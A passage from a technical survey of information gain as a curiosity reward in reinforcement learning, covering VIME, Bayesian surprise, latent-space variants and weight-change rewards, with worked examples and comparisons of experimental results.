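| One left | 2, 1 | 0.637 | 0.137 |
| Ten left, ten right | 11, 11 | 0.693 | 0.022 |
| Twenty left | 21, 1 | 0.185 | 0.019 |

After twenty pulls, expected surprisal (the entropy column) is almost four times as high for the random lever as for the reliable one, but the expected gain is nearly the same for both. Sun and colleagues prove that the expected gain is always below (S − 1)/2n, so in the discrete case too it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations, whatever was observed.

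The last row also shows that expected and realised gain can differ widely. The agent estimates a 1 in 22 chance that the lever will go right, which would force a large revision and yield 0.400 nats. Almost all of the expected gain of 0.019 nats comes from that possibility, since another left would yield only 0.001. If the lever always goes left, the agent will keep expecting about eighteen times the gain it gets.

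### From experimental design to curious agents

The measure predates curiosity-driven reinforcement learning. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) applied Shannon's theory of communication to the choice of experiments, using a prior over the parameters to represent what the experimenter already knows. Lindley intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

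A statistician can usually run any experiment on the list, but an agent has to get to the right place first, so a good action may teach nothing itself but lead somewhere informative. To handle this, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, used Q-learning, a model-free method that learns from experience how much future reward each action in each state leads to. Their reward was the change in the agent's estimated transition probabilities after each step. The estimates were observed frequencies and didn't come from a posterior, so the reward only approximated information gain, even in a table. They measured the change in three ways: the sum of the absolute changes, the change in entropy, and the KL divergence between successive estimates. The KL divergence shrinks as 1/c² after c visits, because the divergence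 between two nearby distributions depends on the square of their difference. The paper incorrectly includes it when stating that all three measures shrink in proportion to 1/c, and concludes that the choice between them should matter little.

The experiments compared the curious agent only with one that acted at random, in environments where nearly everything worth learning was in one state. The smaller environment had ten states. Nine were deterministic, with nine actions that did nothing and one that led to the next state. In the tenth, every action led to a random state. After 1,024 steps the curious agent's model was much worse than the random agent's, with a total error of 67.7 against 3.0, because the curious agent had not yet learned through Q-learning where the reward was. By 262,144 steps its model was better, with an error of 0.35 against 1.07. In a version with 100 states, the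 curious agent gained nearly all the information in the environment in 26 million steps, while the random agent took 1.6 billion.

Itti and Baldi arrived at the same KL divergence while studying human attention and named it Bayesian surprise. They used it to predict where people look in a video. *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013) explains their unit, the "wow", which corresponds to a twofold change in the probability of a model.

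### When gains add up

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards along a trajectory, and it isn't obvious that information gains can be added. Sun and colleagues show that they can, but only in expectation. Suppose the agent's history grows from h to h′ and then to h″, and write g(h″ ‖ h) for the KL divergence from its beliefs after h to its beliefs after h″. Then, for an agent that has reached h′ and looks ahead,

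E[ g(h″ ‖ h) ] = g(h′ ‖ h) + E[ g(h″ ‖ h′) ]

The proof again uses the fact that future posteriors average out to the present one.

The sum of the gains from outcomes that have already happened can be meaningless. Suppose the coin lands tails and then heads. Tails lowers the agent's belief in the first kind of coin from 0.9 to 0.5, a gain of 0.511 nats, and heads raises it back to 0.9, a gain of another 0.368. The agent has collected 0.879 nats of reward and believes what it believed at the start. Sun and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 samples, where the sum of the gains rises steadily while the divergence from the prior goes up and down. If the agent's predictions are right, it can't earn extra reward from such reversals on average, because the expected total is still the mutual information between everything it will see and θ.

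Additivity in expectation is what permits planning. Sun and colleagues define a curiosity value for each action, equal to its expected gain plus the expected value of the best action available afterwards:

q(h, a) = g(a ‖ h) + E[ max q(h′, a′) ]

Here h′ is the history after action a and its outcome. Working backwards from the last step gives the policy with the highest expected total gain over the agent's lifetime. The calculation has to follow every sequence of actions and outcomes, since each leads to a different posterior. With ten actions and ten possible outcomes, looking ten steps ahead means following 10²⁰ sequences. If the lifetime is endless, the total gain can also grow without limit. Even for a single coin of unknown bias, it grows as the logarithm of the number of tosses. Discounting keeps the total finite in environments with finitely many states.

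Sun and colleagues' practical algorithm holds the posterior fixed while it plans. At each step, the agent treats its current transition probabilities as true and its current expected gains as fixed rewards, and solves the resulting ordinary planning problem in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. It then acts once, updates its counts and plans again. This approximation ignores that a second visit yields less information than the first. Sun and colleagues prove that the resulting error falls with the square of the smallest count, and that the approximate values converge on the exact ones if every state can be reached from every other.

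They illustrate this with two clusters of five states joined by a corridor of 50. Moves in the corridor are deterministic and moves in the clusters are random. In what they describe as a typical run of 4,000 steps, Q-learning on realised gain never left the first cluster. The corridor stopped yielding information after a few attempts, so its value dropped before the agent had reached the other end. The planner and an agent that greedily took the action with the highest expected gain both crossed, and the planner learned most, especially early on. This is only one run, but it shows the weakness of model-free learning here. Q-learning can pass value back only from states the agent has visited.

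### Tests in small worlds

In *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, Little and Sommer (2013) ran a broader comparison on 200 random environments of each of three types. Dense Worlds have ten states, four actions and arbitrary transition probabilities. Mazes have 36 rooms, unreliable movement in four directions, and 30 hidden transporters that drop the agent in a room it can't easily leave. In 1-2-3 Worlds, one action leads to a single state, another to either of two states, and the last to any of three. They scored each agent by its missing information, which is the total KL divergence from the true transition probabilities to the agent's estimates.

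Little and Sommer's "predicted information gain" is the expected KL divergence between successive predictions of the next state, whereas Sun and colleagues compare successive posteriors over the parameters. Little and Sommer prove that their quantity equals the expected fall in missing information. It therefore measures only the improvement in the next prediction, and it shrinks faster with the number of pulls n, as 1/n² instead of 1/n. For the lever, it starts at 0.057 nats, against 0.193 for the parameter version, and after ten pulls with each outcome it is 0.001 against 0.022.

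How much the signal helped depended on how hard the environment was to navigate. In Dense Worlds, acting at random was almost as good as a hypothetical agent that could jump to any state, which left little room for any signal to help. In Mazes, greedily maximising predicted gain was no better than acting at random, but planning ten steps ahead with the same signal brought the largest improvement in the study. In 1-2-3 Worlds, the greedy agent beat random action, and planning improved on it further. Q-learning on past gains, the approach of Storck and colleagues, generally did worse than random action and had the same slow start that they had reported.

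Little and Sommer also interrupted the agents and tested how well each one's model worked for reaching a given state or collecting randomly placed rewards. The planner with predicted gain was the only strategy in the top group in every type of world, which supports the idea that a generally accurate model is useful for tasks the agent hasn't been told about. However, all the agents had priors that matched the process that generated the worlds, an advantage that real agents lack. Little and Sommer leave exploration under false priors to future work.

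### Why the posterior is out of reach for neural networks

The exact calculations rely on the posterior staying in the same family as the prior, Gaussian or Dirichlet, after each observation. The agent updates two numbers for a Gaussian or adds 1 to a count for a Dirichlet, and the KL divergence has a formula. Tables of counts are impractical for most problems of interest, though. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a simulated walking robot whose states and actions together have 26 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten bins would require 10²⁶ table entries.

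A neural network can handle the robot, but Bayes' rule then needs the probability that the agent assigned to the observed next state,

p(s′ | s, a) = ∫ p(s′ | s, a, θ) p(θ) dθ

with θ now standing for every weight in the network. The prediction depends on the weights in a complicated, nonlinear way, so the integral has no closed form. Nor can the agent do it by brute force: trying ten values for each weight of a tiny network with 1,000 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ evaluations. Even writing down the posterior is a problem, because it no longer belongs to a family that a few numbers describe. And realised gain calls for a fresh posterior after every transition.

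With the predictive form, H(Y) − H(Y | θ), the agent doesn't have to compute the new posterior, but it still has to average over the current one. Any practical method therefore has to replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. Houthooft and colleagues use a separate Gaussian for each weight, so the KL divergence again has a closed formula.

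## How does variational inference estimate information gain in a neural network?

Variational inference approximates an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Houthooft and colleagues' method, VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), uses it to maintain a distribution over the weights of a world model. The agent's reward for a transition is an estimate of how far that transition would move the distribution.

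### A Gaussian for every weight

VIME treats the weights as independent and gives each weight θᵢ its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Their joint distribution is q(θ; φ), where φ lists all the means and standard deviations, so a network with 1,000 weights has 2,000 numbers to learn. To make a prediction, the agent draws a set of weights from q and runs the network with them. Predictions from different draws should agree where the network has plenty of data and differ elsewhere.

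Training chooses φ to maximise the variational lower bound:

L = E[ log p(D | θ) ] − KL( q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ) )

The expectation is over weights drawn from q. The first term is high when those weights fit the data D, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The bound is useful because of an identity:

log p(D) = L + KL( q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ | D) )

The left side doesn't depend on φ, so any increase in L brings q closer to the true posterior by the same amount. Houthooft and colleagues estimate L from samples of the weights, drawn ten at a time, which avoids computing the intractable integral. They train the model once per epoch, after each round of data collection, on random samples from a pool of recent transitions.

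### The reward for one transition

The agent also needs to know where its beliefs would go after one more transition. VIME estimates this in five steps:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and observes s′.
2. It considers a hypothetical update on this transition alone, with its current beliefs q(θ; φ) as the prior. The ideal update minimises a loss ℓ with two terms: the KL divergence from the new beliefs to the old ones, and the average surprisal of s′ under the new beliefs. If q could take any shape, the minimum would be exactly the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.
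3. VIME doesn't carry out this minimisation. It takes a single second-order step, which means dividing the gradient of ℓ by a curvature. It uses only the curvature of the KL term, which is 1/σᵢ² for each mean and 2/σᵢ² for each standard deviation. Since the weights are independent, the curvature matrix H is diagonal and easy to invert.
4. The estimated information gain is the KL divergence that a step of size λ would produce, approximately ½ λ² ∇ℓᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.
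5. VIME divides this by a running median of earlier values and adds the result, times a weight η, to the task reward.

The agent then discards the hypothetical update. Its actual model stays fixed until the end of the epoch, so the agent can compute the rewards for many transitions in parallel.

If gᵢ and hᵢ are the gradients of ℓ with respect to μᵢ and σᵢ, the fourth step comes to

½ λ² Σ [ σᵢ² gᵢ² + ½ σᵢ² hᵢ² ]

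The reward for a transition is large when fitting it would change weights that the agent is unsure about, and small when it would change weights that the agent knows precisely, because σᵢ² is small for those weights.

### A network with one weight

The three sources make the formula concrete. Suppose the network has a single weight θ, its prediction is θ, and the agent's belief is N(m, t²). A reading y with noise variance s² gives a gradient of −(y − m)/s² for the mean and t/s² for the standard deviation, so

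reward = ½ λ² [ t² (y − m)² / s⁴ + t⁴ / 2s⁴ ]

The main term is the squared prediction error multiplied by the agent's ignorance and divided by the square of the noise variance. The reward, averaged over the agent's own predictions, is ½ λ² (k + 1.5k²), where k = t²/s².

| Source | k = t²/s² | Exact expected gain (nats) | VIME estimate with a full step, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.347 | 1.250 |
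| B | 0.111 | 0.053 | 0.065 |
| C | 0.0011 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

The estimate ranks observations correctly, and its values are accurate when a single observation can provide only a little information. Houthooft and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which makes every value 10,000 times smaller. This doesn't affect the final reward, because each value is divided by a median that shrinks by the same factor.

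### What the approximations do to the signal

The error for source A comes from using a single step. VIME assumes that the KL term curves much more sharply than the log-likelihood, so it treats the log-likelihood as locally linear. For source A, the two curvatures are equal, and a full step moves the agent's guess all the way to the reading, whereas Bayes' rule would move it halfway. The overshoot grows with the agent's uncertainty. With t² = 100 and s² = 1, the exact gain is 2.3 nats and the estimate is 7,550 nats. Early in training, the estimates for a few transitions that the agent knows nothing about can therefore be far larger than the rest. Sampling adds a smaller upward bias, because squaring a noisy gradient adds its variance. With ten draws, this raises the main term for A by 5%.

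Treating the weights as independent can hide uncertainty in the agent's predictions. Suppose the prediction is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, both weights start at N(0, 1), the noise variance is 1, and the agent takes 100 readings at the input (1, 1). These readings give a precise estimate of the sum of the weights but no information about their difference. The true variance of the prediction is therefore 0.01 at (1, 1) but 2 at a new input, (1, −1). The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/101, which makes the prediction variance 0.02 at both inputs. The exact expected information gain is about 110 times higher at the new input than at (1, 1), but VIME's reward would be only about three times higher, and that difference would come entirely from larger prediction errors at the new input.

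VIME updates its model once per epoch, so it measures every transition in a batch against the same beliefs from before the update. If an agent takes 100 readings from source A in one epoch, it gains 2.3 nats of information in total. Rewarding each reading as if it were the first would give a total reward of 34.7 nats, even if each gain were calculated exactly.

The replay pool further weakens the link between reward and learning. In most of the experiments, each epoch adds 5,000 transitions to a pool of 100,000, and the model then trains on 5,000 random draws from the pool. Once the pool is full, each transition stays for 20 epochs and is drawn once on average, so about 37% of transitions leave without the model ever training on them, even though the agent has already received a reward for learning from them. Houthooft and colleagues use the pool because consecutive transitions are strongly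 correlated, which destabilises training, and because the pool limits the build-up of errors in the posterior.

Dividing information gain by its median can keep the reward from fading as the model learns. In the one-weight network, the ratio settles into a fixed distribution with an average of about 2.2, however many readings the agent has taken. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the reward does fade, because the variance of the KL divergences goes to zero once the model has learned everything, but the median goes to zero as well. The agent still earns more in places it has visited less, so the reward remains useful for choosing between them. However, the agent loses a guarantee that Caron and colleagues derive for undivided information gain, which is that the value it assigns to each state converges to that state's value in the original task as the gain vanishes.

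### How noise can pass for learning

The hypothetical update requires a probability for s′, and therefore a noise model. In *VASE*, Xu, McCane and Szymanski (2019) use a Bayesian network of the same design and give every prediction a Gaussian error with a constant standard deviation. They set this constant, which they call arbitrary, to 5, although in most of their tasks they scale the observations to a standard deviation of 1.

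Underestimating the noise inflates VIME's reward just as it inflates exact information gain. In the one-weight network, if the model assumes a noise variance v and the true variance is s², the reward after many readings is about s²/v times what it should be. A constant v can be correct at only one noise level, so noisier places get too much reward relative to quieter ones. Dividing by the median doesn't fix this, because it leaves the ratio of rewards between places unchanged.

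This is milder than the noisy TV problem with raw prediction error, because the reward still falls with every visit. With v = 1, an agent that always went where the reward was highest would end up visiting a place with noise variance 9 nine times as often as a place with noise variance 1, but it wouldn't stay there permanently. A real network uses the same weights for many places, so the effects of visits to different places overlap and this ratio is only a rough guide.

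The remedy is a network that predicts a variance for each state and action. Caron and colleagues used an ensemble of these networks on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Their estimate of expected information gain fell towards zero in much the same way whether the noise was constant or varied with the car's position and speed. The entropy of the prediction levelled off at a higher value than the information gain, and that value was higher still when the noise varied.

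### The VIME experiments

Houthooft and colleagues first tested VIME on three simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. The agent gets a reward of 1 for escaping the valley on the right side in MountainCar, for swinging a pole upright in CartPoleSwingup, and for moving a two-legged robot more than five units forward in HalfCheetah. They trained the policy with TRPO, a standard model-free method, and compared three versions of the agent over ten random seeds: one that explored only through Gaussian noise in its actions, one rewarded for the squared prediction error of the Bayesian network, and one with VIME.

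VIME reached the goal in most cases, while the agent with noisy actions almost never did and the prediction-error agent also did badly. In the one-weight network, VIME's reward differs from squared error mainly in its weighting by ignorance, so the comparison suggests that this weighting matters even without added noise in the environment.

SwimmerGather is a harder task, in which a two-link robot has to collect apples and avoid bombs. The robot must first learn to swim, which earns no reward. In earlier benchmark tests with noisy actions, no algorithm had made progress on the task. With VIME, the robot learned coordinated swimming movements and began to earn rewards, which Houthooft and colleagues call "promising results".

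They also added VIME to three policy learners on tasks with more informative rewards. It helped in most cases and kept two of the learners from settling on poor solutions in DoublePendulum and MountainCar. It was redundant in CartPole, where following the reward leads to the best policy. Adding random noise to the rewards brought no improvement, so the benefit didn't come from disturbing the learner alone. On MountainCar, VIME worked with a wide range of η values.

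Xu and colleagues later reran VIME on sparse-reward tasks, with 20 runs each. It did best on MountainCar and started well on DoublePendulum, but their own method overtook it there. Their method also did well on CartPoleSwingup, HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant. Their reward is the average surprisal of s′ over weights drawn from q, minus a multiple of the entropy of q. They prove that the average surprisal equals the surprisal of the averaged prediction plus a KL divergence between the beliefs before and after the update. Because the entropy term is the same for every transition in an epoch, the reward still contains all the aleatoric noise that information gain is meant to exclude. The method's success suggests that these benchmarks have too little noise to show the main advantage of information gain.

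### Letting weights depend on each other

*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) replaced VIME's independent weights with a matrix-variate Gaussian. This distribution has one covariance matrix for the rows of a layer's weight matrix and another for the columns. The covariance of any two weights in the layer is the product of their row covariance and their column covariance. For a 32-by-32 layer, the two matrices need about 1,000 numbers, roughly as many as independent variances need, while a full covariance matrix would need about 524,000. Weights in different layers remain independent.

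Zhang and colleagues checked the posterior on eight small regression datasets by comparing its predictive variances with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treated as the truth. The correlation between the two sets of variances ranged from 0.32 to 0.92 with independent weights and from 0.60 to 0.96 with the matrix-variate posterior, which had the higher correlation on every dataset.

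Zhang and colleagues then ran VIME with both posteriors on sparse versions of MountainCar, CartPoleSwingup and DoublePendulum, again with TRPO and ten seeds. The matrix-variate version learned considerably faster on all three. They attribute this to better uncertainty estimates, because the policy learner was the same throughout. But the training method for the world model also changed. In their regression tests, the new method converged in about half as many iterations as the one VIME uses, so the agent may have benefited from a model that learned faster. They had a version of the new method with independent weights, which could have separated the two explanations, but they didn't include it in the reinforcement learning test. Better variances also didn't always help them choose training examples for regression, and choosing by predictive variance was sometimes worse than choosing at random.

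More recent work avoids a distribution over all of a network's weights. Caron and colleagues tried Gaussian processes, which give an exact posterior over functions but need more computation as data accumulate, and deep kernels, which apply a Gaussian process to features from a neural network. They used sparse approximations of both to limit the computation. On a chain of 50 states with the main reward at the far end, these agents did much better than VIME. However, they also used their models to plan ahead, whereas VIME gave a bonus to a model-free learner. Planning probably explains most of the gap, because an agent that planned with an ensemble, a cruder approximation to the posterior, did almost as well. On the noisy Mountain Car, a model-free agent with the ensemble's information gain as its bonus never reached the goal within 1,000 steps. An agent that planned with the ensemble did so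 in 17 of 20 runs when the noise was constant.

Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, drop the learned model altogether. They pass each state through 1,024 fixed random cosine functions to get a feature vector f, and keep a Gaussian posterior over a linear function of those features. The expected gain then has a closed form:

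½ log( 1 + fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f )

The matrix Σ starts as a multiple of the identity and grows with every feature vector added. The gain is again ½ log(1 + t²/s²), but the uncertainty is about an imaginary smooth function of the state. The formula doesn't use the outcome of an action, so the reward works like a visit count that also covers neighbouring states, much as random network distillation does. Radji and Maillard update Σ with only one state in sixteen, mainly to stop the gain from vanishing too soon.

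In their tests, with 32 seeds per task, VIME did very well on sparse versions of Ant and Walker2D but poorly on some other tasks, while the random-feature bonus was more consistent. They ran all the methods with common default settings and trained each neural network for one gradient step per batch. Houthooft and colleagues had used 500 steps per epoch, so VIME may have failed partly because its model was undertrained.

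### Uncertainty about a latent state

Other methods compute information gain in a latent space, a compact internal description of the environment. This reduces the computation but can change what the agent is uncertain about.

*Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (Barron, Ben Amor and Obst, 2018) stays close to VIME. It describes each state using the last hidden layer of the agent's value network, which estimates future reward. A linear Bayesian model predicts the next description from the current one and the action, and VIME's formula applied to this model gives the curiosity reward. The uncertainty is still about the parameters of a world model, but that model covers only what the value network represents. The network may leave out an object that doesn't affect future reward, and the agent then gets no curiosity reward for learning how that object behaves.

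The description also changes as the value network trains, though Barron and colleagues found that these changes often reduced the model's error early on. Over three seeds, their method solved sparse versions of Acrobot and MountainCar faster than VIME and did slightly better on Walker2D. On Ant, with its ordinary reward, both methods did slightly worse than an agent with no bonus. *Bayesian Curiosity for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly uses a neural network to turn the observation into features, then uses the uncertainty of a Bayesian linear regression on those features as the reward.

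*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2021) uses distributions over a latent code z′ for the next state, rather than over the network's weights. Before the next state s′ arrives, the model predicts a distribution p(z′ | s, a). Afterwards, a second network uses the actual state to produce q(z′ | s, a, s′). The reward is KL(q ‖ p). Both distributions are Gaussian, so the agent can compute the reward without a gradient or a hypothetical update.

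This reward measures uncertainty about what will happen this time rather than about how the environment works. If the latent code records whether a fair coin landed heads or tails, the reward under an ideally trained model is 0.69 nats on every toss, no matter how many tosses the model has been trained on. The method resists noise only if the latent code leaves the noise out. Training can produce such a code because it penalises the same KL divergence, so leaving out a detail lowers the total loss when encoding it would add more to the KL penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error.

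In the tests by Mazzaglia and colleagues, the method did resist noise. They trained it on pairs of images in which a handwritten 0 always led to a 1, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. By the end, both kinds of transition earned about the same reward, while the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation still gave more to the random one. They also added an action to Mountain Car that replaced an extra number in the state with a random one. In one version, the car froze in place while the agent used this action, and in the other it kept rolling without power. The agents had no task reward, and the scores are the average percentage of the car's possible states that they visited, over eight seeds:

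| Agent | No noise | Noise, car frozen | Noise, car rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.8 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| VIME | 89.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Random actions | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

When noise was added, VIME lost some coverage, but far less than the prediction-error agent. This is direct evidence that information gain over weights helps against noise, even with VIME's approximations. However, the noise was a single number between −1 and 1, and a latent code can easily omit something so small. Without added noise, VIME covered about 49% of the states on HalfCheetah, against 60% for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and 73% for latent Bayesian surprise.

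Two papers from 2026 also define information gain over something other than weights. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses a world model that turns random noise into possible future latent states. It treats each noise sample as a "seed" of the world and justifies its bonus as the information the next latent state would give about the seed. That information is worth having if the seeds stand for fixed facts the agent hasn't yet observed, such as what lies behind a door, but the bonus includes aleatoric noise if they also stand for chance events.

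In *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), the agent plays a series of matches with hidden rules and hidden objects called relics. Its reward is the decrease in the entropy of its beliefs about both, weighted less with each match. These beliefs cover a few quantities that the agent can use in later matches, so the reward is much closer to the task than information gain over thousands of network parameters. But the reward can be negative, because it is a decrease in entropy rather than a KL divergence.

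Elmoznino and colleagues replace the weight posterior with an in-context learner, a network that adapts its predictions to the history in its input while its weights stay fixed. To estimate how much the agent learned from an observation, they use predictions made with that observation masked out of the history. The estimate matches information gain only if the network's predictions are exactly Bayesian, with and without the mask. The environment's rules must also stay the same, and its present state must eventually stop affecting its future.

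## Can the size of a weight update stand in for information gain?

VIME keeps a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, whereas an ordinary neural network stores a single value. The ordinary network's weights still change when it trains on an observation, and the change can be measured simply by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) calls the size of this update "weight change" and proposes it as a curiosity reward. How well weight change approximates information gain depends on the learner, because some learners make large updates in response to pure noise.

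### From KL divergence to weight change

Suppose the agent's belief about a parameter is Gaussian, and an observation moves its mean from μ to μ′ but leaves its width, the standard deviation σ, unchanged. In the KL formula for two Gaussians, the logarithm is then zero and the variances contribute ½, which cancels the −½. The information gain is therefore

KL = (μ′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

A network that stores only the mean can compute the numerator. (The general formula in Linke and colleagues omits a factor of one half on the logarithm and takes the divergence in the opposite direction, but neither slip affects the equal-width case.)

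In the three sources, each reading does narrow the belief, so the squared-change term captures only part of the gain. It averages ½K, where K is again the fraction of the error by which Bayes' rule moves the estimate. For source A, this is 0.250 nats of the full 0.347, and the narrowing accounts for the rest. The shortfall is largest when the agent knows least about a source and negligible once it knows the source well. With t² = 100 and s² = 1, the exact gain is 2.31 nats, but the squared-change term averages 0.495. Its average can never exceed 0.5, however much the agent learns.

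Weight change also drops the division by 2σ², which affects the ranking of sources more. The expected squared change is Kt², which equals the fall in the variance of the belief. For A, the variance falls from 1 to 0.5, so the expected squared change is 0.5. Squared weight change therefore measures the absolute fall in variance, whereas information gain measures the proportional fall. After n readings from a flat prior, the expected squared change is s²/(n(n + 1)), so a source with nine times the noise variance gives nine times the reward after the same number of readings.

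An agent that always sampled the source with the highest expected squared change would switch from A to B after two readings, instead of after eight with information gain. In the long run it would take about three readings from B for each one from A, instead of equal numbers from both. The three-to-one split is better for minimising the total squared error of the estimates, because the noisier source needs more readings.

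### Introspective learners

These figures assume that the learner moves its estimate by the Bayesian fraction K of each error, and K shrinks as it learns. Many learners instead use a fixed fraction α, which makes the expected squared change in the estimate α²(t² + s²).

| Source | Bayesian step K | Expected gain (nats) | Expected squared change, Bayesian step | Expected squared change, fixed step of 0.1 |
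|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

With a fixed step, squared weight change is squared prediction error multiplied by 0.01, so C ranks above A again. More readings don't fix this, because the estimate keeps following the noise. The expected squared change for B settles at about 0.095. The learner also gets worse at predicting C, with the expected squared error of its estimate rising from 0.01 to 0.47.

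Linke and colleagues use the term "introspective" for a learner that raises its step size when it can make progress and lowers it when it can't. They treat this as a matter of degree, with an exact Bayesian learner at one end and a learner that updates at random at the other. Their practical version is a method from 2012 called Autostep, which gives each learner its own step size and adjusts it after every error:

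1. The learner keeps a running average of its recent errors, with their signs.
2. If the new error has the same sign as this average, the estimate has been lagging behind the target, and Autostep raises the step size.
3. If the signs differ, the estimate has been overshooting, and Autostep lowers the step size.

If a target is noisy but has a fixed mean, the errors soon scatter around zero and the step size shrinks. If the learner already predicts the target perfectly, the error is zero, so the weights don't change whatever the step size.

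Linke and colleagues also give a more general argument for fixing the learner instead of the reward. A complicated reward can compensate for a learner that keeps adjusting to noise only if the system can detect that this is happening, and the learner could use the same information to stop. The argument is sound, but it leaves the learner with the equally hard problem of distinguishing noise from what it has not yet learned. Autostep needs many errors to establish that they scatter around zero, and until then a noisy source produces too much reward.

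### The testbed

Linke and colleagues compared 15 intrinsic rewards in an environment with one state and several actions. Each action produces a reading from one target, and a separate learner with a single weight tracks that target's mean. A simple bandit algorithm uses only the intrinsic reward to learn how often to choose each action. The score is the error of all the learners' estimates against the true means, which the agent never observes.

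The first problem has four targets. One is constant, two are "distractors" with a fixed mean and a noise variance of 1, and one is a "drifter" whose mean changes by a small random amount at every time step. A good agent learns the constant quickly, takes longer to learn the distractors, and then spends most of its time on the drifter, the only target that keeps requiring new readings. In a second problem, the targets swap roles without warning after 50,000 steps.

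In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, the journal version of the study, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020) tested 14 rewards with more than 50,000 combinations of settings and 200 runs of each. With a fixed step size, rewarding weight change sent the agent to the distractors, as the arithmetic for source C predicts. Their version of information gain, which they call Bayesian surprise, did the same. With Autostep, both rewards led to nearly ideal choices.

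Some rewards did well with fixed steps, but only after careful tuning. The variance of the learner's recent predictions did well with a very long averaging window, which the parameter sweep had selected. The 2019 version calls this success "an artifact of the parameter sweep", because with shorter windows the agent preferred the noisy targets. The size of the average signed error succeeded only with a short window. A third reward, which compared the average squared error in two periods, worked with only one of the window settings tried. When Linke and colleagues replaced the bandit algorithm, this third reward failed even with that setting. The sweep chose settings by the true error, so an agent couldn't have found them on its own.

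Choices can also look good when the learners are learning poorly. In the second problem, one of the error-based rewards came closest to the ideal choices at a fixed step size of 0.0078. At that step size, the learners were so slow that their root-mean-square error was 1.376, compared with 0.313 at a step size of 0.25.

With Autostep, the error in the first problem roughly halved for all the rewards. Weight change had the lowest error, at 0.108, but two other rewards had errors of 0.109 and 0.110. Even a reward that led to nearly uniform sampling had an error of 0.124, so most of the improvement came from the learner rather than the choice of reward. A bad reward could still do harm, since using squared error as the reward led to an error of 0.292. Weight change also needed little tuning, because the agent came to prefer the drifter at all three adaptation speeds that Linke and colleagues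 show.

The third problem has eight targets: three distractors, two drifters, two constants and one that occasionally jumps by about 10. Weight change led to the fastest learning and the lowest final error over 400 runs. With Bayesian surprise as the reward, the learner ended up choosing the jumping target almost every time and did worse than with uniform sampling. This doesn't show that weight change is better than exact information gain, because the learners were not Bayesian. Linke and colleagues calculated surprise from the learner's estimate and a separate running estimate of the target's variance, assuming that every target was Gaussian. They blame this assumption for the failure. Scoring by squared error also favours a reward that measures absolute changes.

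### Longer sequences of actions

An agent that moves around an environment has to learn which actions lead to large weight changes later. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (McLeod, Lo and colleagues, 2022) tested weight change as a reward in a maze with four goals. Two goals give a constant signal, one gives a noisy signal, and one gives a drifting signal. The agent learns to predict the signal it would collect by heading for each goal, and its reward is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights.

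An adaptive step size is not enough to make a learner introspective. McLeod and colleagues used a version of Autostep throughout, but the agent's behaviour depended on the type of learner. With a learner that learned each prediction as a whole, the agent kept going to the noisy goal. The other type learned where a route leads, which doesn't change, separately from what signal the goal gives, which may. With this type, the agent moved on to the drifting goal, as it should. This is probably because the first type spreads each noisy signal over the predictions for every place along the route, while the second confines it to the few weights that represent the goal's signal.

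In Mountain Car, McLeod and colleagues gave the agent two predictions to learn, one about reaching each hilltop. An agent that used the second type of learner and was rewarded for weight change reached both hilltops far more often than a random agent and made more accurate predictions. They stress that this reward doesn't solve exploration by itself, because the agent still has to find where its weights change.

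### Adam, momentum and the scale of weights

For larger networks, Linke and colleagues suggest that Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, could adapt the step sizes. Its update to each weight is

Δw = −η m̂ / √v̂

where η is a fixed step size, m̂ a running average of recent gradients and v̂ a running average of their squares. RMSProp, an older method, uses the latest gradient in place of m̂.

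Dividing by √v̂ removes most of the information that weight change is supposed to measure. Suppose each of the three sources has its own learner trained with RMSProp. The typical gradient is larger for B than for A, but √v̂ is larger by the same factor, so the expected squared change for each source is about η², even after the agent has learned everything. If a single network covers all three sources, v̂ averages over the agent's recent observations, so noisy readings cause larger updates than quiet ones.

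Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, show that this scaling can move step sizes in the wrong direction. They had a learner track a drifting target through noise with a variance of 1. If q is the variance of the drift per step, the best step size is

α* = [ −q + √(q² + 4q) ] / 2

When the target drifts faster, with q rising from 1 to 9, the best step size rises from 0.62 to 0.91. But faster drift also makes the errors larger, and RMSProp reduces its step size when errors grow. It would roughly halve the step size even if the learner tracked the target as well as possible. IDBD, an older method from which Autostep descends, followed the best value closely because it adjusts the step size according to how it affects the error.

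Linke and colleagues nevertheless report qualitatively similar results in their testbed with RMSProp instead of Autostep, although Autostep had lower errors. The problem may therefore be less severe in practice than the arithmetic implies, at least for learners with one weight each.

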